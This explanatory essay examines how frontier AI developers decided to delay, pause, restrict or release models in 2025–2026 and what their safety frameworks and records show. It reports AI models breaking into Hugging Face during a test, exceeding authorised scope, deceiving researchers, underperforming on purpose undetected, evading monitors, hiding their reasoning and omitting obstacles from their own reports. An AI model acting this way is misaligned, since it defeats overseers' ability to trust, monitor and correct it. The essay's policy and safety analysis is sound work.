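On July 11, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release of a model whose weights the company had planned to publish the following week. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that nobody can take weights back once they are out. He did not say that the model had failed any test.

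Before release, OpenAI imitated a capable attacker by retraining the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, then measured its abilities. Even this version was weaker than o3, which OpenAI already offered and had placed below its High threshold. OpenAI published the weights on August 5 under the name gpt-oss.

This tested the fear better than most of the others here, because it measured roughly what a malicious user could do after removing the safeguards. It could not cover better retraining methods that somebody might invent later, which could still be used on the model because its release is permanent.

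### Claude Mythos Preview: access for defenders first

In April 2026, Anthropic feared that attackers would use Claude Mythos Preview to break into important systems. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws before others had an equally strong model.

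In June Anthropic released a version of Mythos that Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* describes as safer. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, said it was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House still ordered Anthropic that month to suspend its Fable and Mythos models over national security concerns. By June 29 Mythos was back online on a limited basis, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had made significant progress.

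The developer and the government looked at the same kind of danger but disagreed about whether the safeguards were good enough. Neither published enough for an outsider to tell who was right.

### GPT-5.6: a delay the developer did not want

The main fear about GPT-5.6 came from US officials, who worried, according to Holmberg, that foreign militaries and intelligence services could exploit the flaws that advanced models find in software. OpenAI described the model as its strongest yet in cybersecurity but placed it below the Critical level.

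In June the White House asked OpenAI to delay a broad release, and OpenAI agreed to proceed in stages. But it objected to making such government control of access the long-term default, saying this "keeps the best tools" from users and businesses. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, also objected, arguing that restricting access to American models put the country's lead at risk. An executive order signed in June was meant to create a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government 30 days before public release.

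The White House cleared GPT-5.6 after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and the company launched it on July 9. Two days later, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They included copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the model. The government had been reviewing what outsiders might do with the model after its release, but this attack could have happened without a release or a malicious user.

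### OpenAI's training pauses

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to restrict training as well as release. OpenAI feared that models still in development might act in misaligned ways. Its evidence was the attack and early signs that Astra, its next model, might be far better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it did smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It also began monitoring all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

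OpenAI announced these measures on August 18 and restarted the large run on August 28. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its August Risk Report. Altman told a journalist that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI had just suffered a much larger attack by its own agents. A company that has found serious gaps in its controls has more reason to stop, so the companies' different positions do not show that OpenAI's models were worse than Anthropic's.

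Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, praised the pause. She argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard and need not fix the length of a delay in advance. This is sensible, but it requires a standard that outsiders can check, because a developer under commercial pressure can always decide it has had enough time. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. He also thought OpenAI, which had recently lost several senior safety staff, would have lost more researchers without a pause.

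### GPT-6 Astra: slowed in August, released in September

OpenAI was concerned that malicious people could use Astra to carry out a major cyberattack, or that Astra could cause one by taking unauthorised action itself. On August 6, it concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. By September 1, it had stronger evidence and judged that Astra did meet the threshold. The evidence included Astra's use of two previously unknown flaws during a test that was supposed to involve known ones.

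**The case for release.** On the same day, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its case had four main parts:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and account monitoring provided further protection.
- Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities at first. OpenAI planned to extend them later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
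- Astra did not misbehave in tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, had tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time.
- Monitors would read the model's reasoning and actions whenever customers used it with tools, and would stop work that looked unauthorised.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. For developers who connect their own software to the model, a flagged task stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

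OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3 and planned to release it to paying users within days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes this first stage as a chance for businesses to repair weaknesses. A few days is much less time than Anthropic gave defenders with Mythos Preview, and many organisations need weeks to repair their software. OpenAI was therefore relying mostly on its safeguards and on the continuing limits on advanced hacking.

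A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one got past the model's own refusals would be about 59% (1 − 0.915^10), so the separate filters matter. The perfect score in the tests modelled on Hugging Face also does not rule out a low rate of failure.

Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and this was the hardest fact to reconcile with the case for release. When testers asked it to underperform on purpose, it did so undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall to break safety rules. OpenAI was therefore relying mainly on Astra's good behaviour to prevent misaligned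 action, with monitoring as a second layer. But tests of good behaviour are less convincing when a model can underperform undetected, so both layers could fail together. Transformer quotes an OpenAI monitoring researcher who was very worried that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it disliked.

OpenAI's framework had also left the standard for Critical safeguards undefined. The company set out what those safeguards had to achieve in the same post that declared Astra had them. Its explanation was more detailed than most, but OpenAI was both setting the standard and judging whether it had met it.

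AISI's results in December supported the judgement about Astra's hacking ability. By then the model had been in public use for three months without causing harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe. This is some evidence that the safeguards were adequate against ordinary criminals, who had strong motives to misuse the model. It is weaker evidence about misaligned action, because such failures may be rare.

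### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled over its own behaviour

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. On September 28 the company announced that it would not go ahead with the release. The fear this time was about how the model behaved during ordinary work. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

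Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* explains that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had also become more persistent, which OpenAI had to weigh against the unauthorised behaviour.

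A model's persistence is probably connected to its attempts to get around restrictions. When a restriction blocks its task, a persistent model may look for a way around it instead of stopping, as OpenAI's long-running model had done in May.

News reports disagree about whether OpenAI cancelled this launch. The Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls it a delay, while most of the others say that OpenAI dropped the launch. OpenAI skipped this version of Astra. On October 26 it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra, a different model in the same series, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

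Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the halt. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared it to refusing to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight, and warned that training a model to pass the test it had failed may leave the underlying problem unsolved.

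Barez's warning matters for judging the next release. OpenAI's standard appears to have been, at least in part, that a new model should behave no worse than the last one. That standard prevents a decline from one model to the next, but it gives little reassurance if the last model was not good enough, or if the new one can do more damage each time it fails.

### Model 2: internal by design

Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and does not intend to release. It did not give fear as its reason for keeping the model internal, so people who cite Model 2 as a model too dangerous to release are claiming more than the company has.

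Anthropic had concerns about Model 2. It was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in ability. It still used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Its release decision kept the model away from malicious outsiders but did little about the risk it considers most pressing in the near term, misaligned action inside the company.

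### The November releases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's concerns about the Fable and Mythos models included misaligned action, a risk it had rated "low" for the previous version. Neither Anthropic's August assessment nor the review METR published four days before the launch covered the new model. Fable 5.2 soon set a record on the Epoch index.

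OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI judged that the model met its Critical threshold in cybersecurity and its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It was also the first model OpenAI released externally that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, so the fears now covered misuse, misaligned action and faster AI research.

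The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with saying this plainly but argues that similar scores mean the company is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them and because the stakes rise with each generation.

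The last finding is worth comparing with the problems in GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had dropped seven weeks earlier partly because it reported its own actions less accurately. The two models' reporting problems may differ in kind or severity. GPT-6.1 Astra had also exceeded its scope more often than GPT-6 Astra, a problem that GPT-6.2 Astra seems not to share. But without results for both models on the same tests, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed or OpenAI had changed the standard.

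Outside testing did change one part of the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the model responded to requests for help evading the screening meant to keep dangerous biological material from the wrong buyers. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix restored a second layer of defence that OpenAI might otherwise have wrongly believed was working. SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the launch. That was enough time to fix a weakness in refusals, but probably not a problem that required months of retraining.

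### Employees who doubt that the next models can be released

A week after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

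According to the sources, more capable models get better at cheating for reward in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safeguards. The sources also described signs that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, which would defeat many current methods.

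Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could be solved. Others wanted to stop releasing frontier models and either use them only inside the companies or offer outsiders specialised products for science or business, without general access to the model. A third group wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

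These sources were anonymous, and some worked outside the two companies. "Many employees" could mean a small minority of the thousands who work there, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. The report therefore doesn't show how common the worry is among staff. But the companies' own documents support much of the technical part. OpenAI had published evidence that its models were getting harder to monitor, and its agents had escaped a test environment in July. The claim that some internal models may be impossible to contain goes furthest beyond the published evidence, and neither company's reply addressed it directly.

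By early December Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported.

### The cases side by side

| Model | Main fear | Kind of risk | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Fake news, spam and impersonation | Misuse | Release in stages over nine months | Little known misuse, and others copied the model |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Harmful advice, and a model that could copy itself | Both | Release after about seven months of testing | No catastrophe, but an earlier launch through Bing |
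| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Help with biological and other weapons | Misuse | Immediate release with extra safeguards | A long gap in the filters for some contractors |
| OpenAI's open-weight model (July 2025) | Dangerous uses after an irreversible release | Misuse | Delay of about three weeks | Permanent release of the weights |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Cyberattacks | Misuse | Access for selected organisations | A safer version in June, then a government suspension |
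| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | Cyberattacks by foreign states | Misuse | Delay at the government's request | Public release on July 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | Cyberattacks by users or by the model | Both | Partial pause, then release with safeguards | AISI's tests supported the capability judgement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Exceeding its authorisation and deceiving people | Misalignment | Cancellation | A successor seven weeks later |
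| Model 2 (August 2026) | None given as the reason | – | Internal use only | Heavy use inside Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Misaligned action, among others | Both | Public release | A record score on the Epoch index |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Cyberattacks, weapons and faster AI research | Both | Public release with safeguards | Complete success in AISI's hardest network test |

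Only one of these models, GPT-6.1 Astra, had a planned launch permanently cancelled. In most of the other cases the developer found safeguards it considered sufficient, and the delays in 2025 and 2026 lasted weeks. The dates are consistent with two explanations. The safeguards may have been good and the companies may have worked quickly, or a company with a finished product may look harder for a way to release it than for a reason not to.

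The shift in concern from misuse towards misalignment also changes what delaying a release can achieve. Defenders can use a few weeks to repair software before attackers get a new hacking tool. If a model deceives its developer, waiting doesn't help unless the developer uses the time to change the model or the controls around it.

### Did any developer cite existential risk?

No developer publicly gave existential risk as its reason for any of these decisions. The developers cited misuse, weapons, cyberattacks or a model's unreliable conduct, which can do great damage without ending humanity. GPT-4's testing came closest to addressing existential risk, because testers checked whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, which would matter in a takeover. They did not find that it could do so effectively.

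This silence does not mean the people involved think the risk is negligible. In September, for example, Hubinger warned about future superintelligence but thought the risk from present models was low. Someone with those beliefs could support every release in the table.

Company policies are another reason, because none of them defines a threshold as a probability of extinction. A decision made because of a less severe risk can still reduce existential risk. GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at keeping to its authorised scope and reporting honestly, the two behaviours people would most need from a system strong enough to take control.

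### Why a withheld model rarely settles the argument

If a developer withholds a model, no one can observe whether releasing it would have caused the feared harm. Supporters can therefore say that the decision prevented a disaster, while critics can call the warning marketing.

A release with strong safeguards is not much more informative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would cause serious harm if anyone could use it freely, and that the safeguards would prevent that harm nine times out of ten. The developer releases the model with the safeguards, and nothing bad happens. The chance that the fear was right is now:

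$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8} \approx 18.4\%$$

It has barely moved from 20%. Better safeguards make people safer but also make a quiet year less informative about the danger.

Caution can also be right when harm was unlikely. If a company withholds ten models, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten would have been harmless. Even then, withholding them might have been a good decision, given how bad a disaster would be.

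Some fears about a model can be partly tested when a rival releases a similar one, as happened with GPT-2, or when the developer releases the same model later. Outside testers can also check a claim about a model's abilities without making it public. AISI did this for GPT-6 Astra, and its results are better evidence about the August warning than three uneventful months of public use.

Fears about a model's own conduct are harder to check this way, because outsiders would need long access to the model in realistic work, which they rarely get for a model that nobody plans to sell. METR's investigators, for example, could not run the research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI could publish the two sets of scores that led to the cancellation next to the scores of the models it released before and after. Outsiders could then see how far the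 model fell short of the standard for release, though they still would not know what it would have done in public.

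## What a developer's record says about its judgement

Outsiders often cannot check a developer's judgement about a new model, but they can look at how the developer handled earlier ones. They can examine how accurate its risk judgements were, how quickly it found and disclosed its failures, whether it kept its commitments, and how much access it gave outsiders. No model has caused an existential catastrophe, so the useful evidence comes from smaller events.

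### Accuracy of past judgements

The clearest success is OpenAI's August 2026 warning that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Later tests by OpenAI and AISI supported the warning. OpenAI has been worse at predicting how its models will behave, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Anthropic's judgements are harder to score because many are ratings such as "low" or "very low", and a year without a catastrophe is consistent with either. At least one judgement rested on a factual mistake. Anthropic rated the risk from known biological weapons "very low" while some of its filters were off.

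Better evidence can also arrive too late to be useful. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models help with dangerous biology, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Mowshowitz criticises much of Anthropic's reasoning, but he thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions seem to have been good, given what the companies knew at the time.

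Google DeepMind has published fewer judgements that anyone could check. The best known is its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reviewers found gaps in the argument but did not show that the conclusion was false.

### Finding and disclosing failures

OpenAI took more than a week to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic was slower to notice that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company found the break-ins only after OpenAI's incident prompted it to search its old records. He adds that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a configuration error best explained the break-ins, and later backed away from the letter.

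Anthropic has a better record on disclosure. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August Risk Report, but had not expected the company to reveal them all. It has also reported small lapses, admitting in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, and that others could not establish the safety margin its policy required. It judged that none of this had added much risk. It then changed the policy to allow six months between rounds instead of three, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

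Public information about incidents at Google is also limited. Axios wrote in August that every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents, but a BBC story reprinted by Nairobi Law Monthly lists only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as having disclosed attacks by their AI tools. Google may have had fewer serious incidents, searched less thoroughly or published less of what it found.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

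Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. It honoured part of this commitment in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. Version 3 of the policy removed the general commitment.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research:

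- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race where some rivals are careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

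Anthropic's main reason was that the least careful companies would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In its announcement, Anthropic added that models had approached its thresholds without clearly passing them, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and that the US government had moved slowly on AI safety. It also thought that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

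According to GovAI, another reason was that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The promise had also always had exceptions. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the next version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

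Many people had nevertheless understood the promise as binding, and GovAI says Anthropic failed to correct them. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI labs worthless. GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not follow.

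Announcing the change was more honest than quietly ignoring the promise. But outsiders now know that Anthropic may withdraw a safety commitment before it becomes hard to keep, so they should rely less on its other long-term commitments.

### Rewritten thresholds

Anthropic has also changed the conditions that trigger its safeguards. It records these changes publicly and usually explains them:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
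|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more testing, and no longer automatically requires stronger safeguards | The abilities it had first described did not need those safeguards |
| February 2026 | A threshold for doubling the speed of AI progress replaces two others, one of which was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job | Part of the general rewrite, after fixed levels had proved ambiguous |
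| April 2026 | The doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, and does not refer to researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| May 2026 | The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is revised | To match the threat more closely |
| July 2026 | The research threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI has made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be | The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement |

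Each reason is plausible. For example, twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. Anthropic has also added thresholds, including the one for sabotage by misaligned models. But most of the changes made a threshold harder to reach or reduced the requirements that applied once a model reached it. Mowshowitz worries that the revised weapons threshold covers only models that replace scarce experts and leaves out models that help make a new weapon in other ways.

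On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the entry-level researcher threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed both the threshold and the requirement. It had already begun publishing reports on sabotage risk voluntarily, so the change did not end its work on the subject.

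The July change took effect a week before the date covered by the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic had to judge whether AI had doubled the speed of progress. Once a model passes the research threshold, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any report that covers the model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. A narrower threshold therefore also delays this requirement, although METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports when no review was required.

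An outsider can't tell from this sequence whether Anthropic rewrote its thresholds to avoid crossing them or because it found real flaws in them as its models got closer and the exact wording began to matter. A developer could make the difference visible by applying the old wording to any model already in use or in testing, and the new wording only to later ones.

### Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

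OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a clause that lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Before relaxing them, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed.

OpenAI presents the clause that lets it relax its safeguards as a response to what other developers release. If a dangerous ability is already widely available, withholding it protects people less. The clause was one of the main targets of criticism in Fortune's coverage (2025). OpenAI has to announce any change, so it cannot relax its safeguards secretly. But it also decides whether the clause's conditions are met, and its safeguards need only be stronger than those of its least careful rival.

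In the same update, OpenAI made AI self-improvement a full category, with thresholds, among the dangers it tracks most closely. It moved self-replication and long-range autonomy to a list of research topics without thresholds, because it thought the ways these abilities could cause harm were not yet well enough understood. Both abilities would matter a great deal if a model tried to escape human control.

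OpenAI began another rewrite of its safety rules in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The day before, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its Critical Capability Levels in September 2025 and added a new kind of level in April 2026. A developer may keep all its promises because it made few. Google's 2024 framework already allowed an alternative to halting, so Google had less to withdraw than Anthropic did.

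The companies' written commitments have not predicted their behaviour very well. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and later paused the general release of new advanced models anyway. OpenAI had a rule to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it stopped only part of its work on Astra. Mowshowitz now takes such documents seriously but not literally. He expects a company to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to respond to an obviously dangerous model even if it crosses none.

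### How outsiders grade the frameworks

The non-profit SaferAI compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each framework on 65 criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices already used in the group would have scored 54%, so the field's immaturity only partly explains the low scores.

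Several weaknesses matter for existential risk. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning. For loss of control, companies usually described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. They warned that if companies measure risk against their competitors, they could lower their standards together.

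These scores measure written commitments, and a company could be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests. The scoring also involved subjective judgement, and Anthropic's score predates version 3 of its policy. The scores are more useful for assessing whether anyone could tell if a company broke its commitments than for assessing which company judges risk best.

### The model Anthropic did not give to AISI

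In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first letting AISI test it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, though comparable American organisations did get access. The model was available only to approved partners.

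Anthropic did not explain the decision publicly. The British government did not criticise the company, and said AISI still worked closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent". Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models.

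Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until US officials had checked them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On October 12 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. He was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but warned that no arrangement is certain to last when a country relies on someone else's technology (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

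Neil Lawrence of the University of Cambridge suggested that the government might also have been behind the first decision. If it was, the episode is weak evidence about Anthropic's attitude to risk. Anthropic could have helped outsiders judge this by giving its reason. In October it gave METR's staff much closer access than the access AISI had lost, so a general wish to avoid scrutiny is a less likely explanation.

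OpenAI followed in November with a pilot that embeds Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but the arrangement is too new to have much of a record. Google has agreed to reviews by the US government before release, and it gave METR access to internal models for METR's study in early 2026. Google has published no comparable arrangement for outside staff to examine its risk assessments from within.

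### Calvin and Amodei: one record, two readings

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published nine reasons to doubt that Anthropic was acting on its own warnings. Amodei replied at length. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange, which can be grouped as follows:

| Calvin's evidence | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team, $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business that began before Anthropic called for a slower pace |
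| Version 3 of the safety policy, and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules for internal use | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
| The letter to Congress, the comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made. It had supported California's Senate Bill 53 when AI regulation was politically unpopular, blocked many biology requests, delayed Mythos and refused to sell to companies based in China. It had also clashed with the Pentagon and given stock to a public benefit fund. He says these far outweigh Calvin's list. He also argues that Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to show the rest of the industry that responsible development is possible.

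Mowshowitz agrees that the choices had serious downsides, but thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons. Like Anthropic's compliance framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separates what the law requires from the company's own safety policy.

An outsider can weigh each item by asking how much more likely a careful company would be to do it than a careless one. Both would buy computers, so Amodei is right that the computing deals reveal little about caution, even if they raise the stakes of a mistake. Filters that turn away paying customers are better evidence of caution. The weaker safety policy counts somewhat against Anthropic, because a careless company would have wanted the change and a careful one might have resisted it.

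Each man also chose the items that supported his case. A list agreed before the year began would be a fairer test. Even if Amodei won the argument, he would have shown only that Anthropic was willing to make sacrifices for safety, and a company that sincerely cares about safety can still misread its own tests.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Developers gain from playing risk down, because customers are more likely to buy products they think are safe, and governments are less likely to restrict them. Critics say developers also gain from exaggerating risk. A model that is "too dangerous to release" sounds powerful, and public fear may lead to regulation that large companies can afford and smaller rivals cannot. For these reasons, many people dismissed Hubinger's warning about extinction as fear marketing.

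Calvin's description of Anthropic's draft bill gives some support to the charge about regulation. The bill included useful safety rules, but he thought it would also have made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company's model. The charge fits some warnings better than others. Saying that a model is brilliant at hacking may attract customers who want a capable model, but few customers would be attracted to a model that lied to its own developers, as OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra did.

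If a careful company and a careless one would both say the same thing, the statement does not help an outsider to tell them apart. A costly act is more informative if careful companies are more willing to pay the cost. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful developers withhold a model 30% of the time, and careless ones 5%. If this developer withholds one, the chance that it is careful becomes:

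$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 86\%$$

If it releases the model, the chance falls only to about 42%, because careful developers also release most of their models.

The result depends heavily on why careless developers withhold models. If they did so 20% of the time for publicity, withholding a model would raise the chance that a developer is careful to only 60%. If a government ordered the delay and both careful and careless developers obeyed, the chance would stay at 50%. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request is therefore much weaker evidence of caution than its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the White House had not requested.

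The same reasoning applies to spending on safety. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes new monitoring that requires extra computing power. This is a real cost, but OpenAI accepted it soon after a very public failure, when even a careless company would have wanted to do something visible. Accepting it a month before the attack would have been stronger evidence of caution.

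GovAI regrets the loss of Anthropic's old promise partly because a pause would have been a credible signal that the company thought the danger was serious. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies a release would not have the same effect.

### What ten safe generations show

A developer might answer all these doubts by pointing out that none of its models has ever caused a catastrophe. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple rule for judging such a record. Suppose that every generation has the same unknown chance *p* of causing a catastrophe and that, before seeing any of them, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* safe generations, the chance that the next one causes a catastrophe is:

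$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

After ten safe generations, the chance that the next one is unsafe is therefore 1 in 12, or about 8%. The developer would need 98 safe generations to bring it down to 1%.

This is not a realistic estimate of the risk. With no record, the rule gives the first generation a 50% chance of catastrophe, which hardly anyone would have believed of GPT-2. A common alternative, which gives more weight to values of *p* near 0 and 1, gives the next generation a 1 in 22 chance after ten safe ones. With such a short record, the estimate depends largely on what someone believed at the start.

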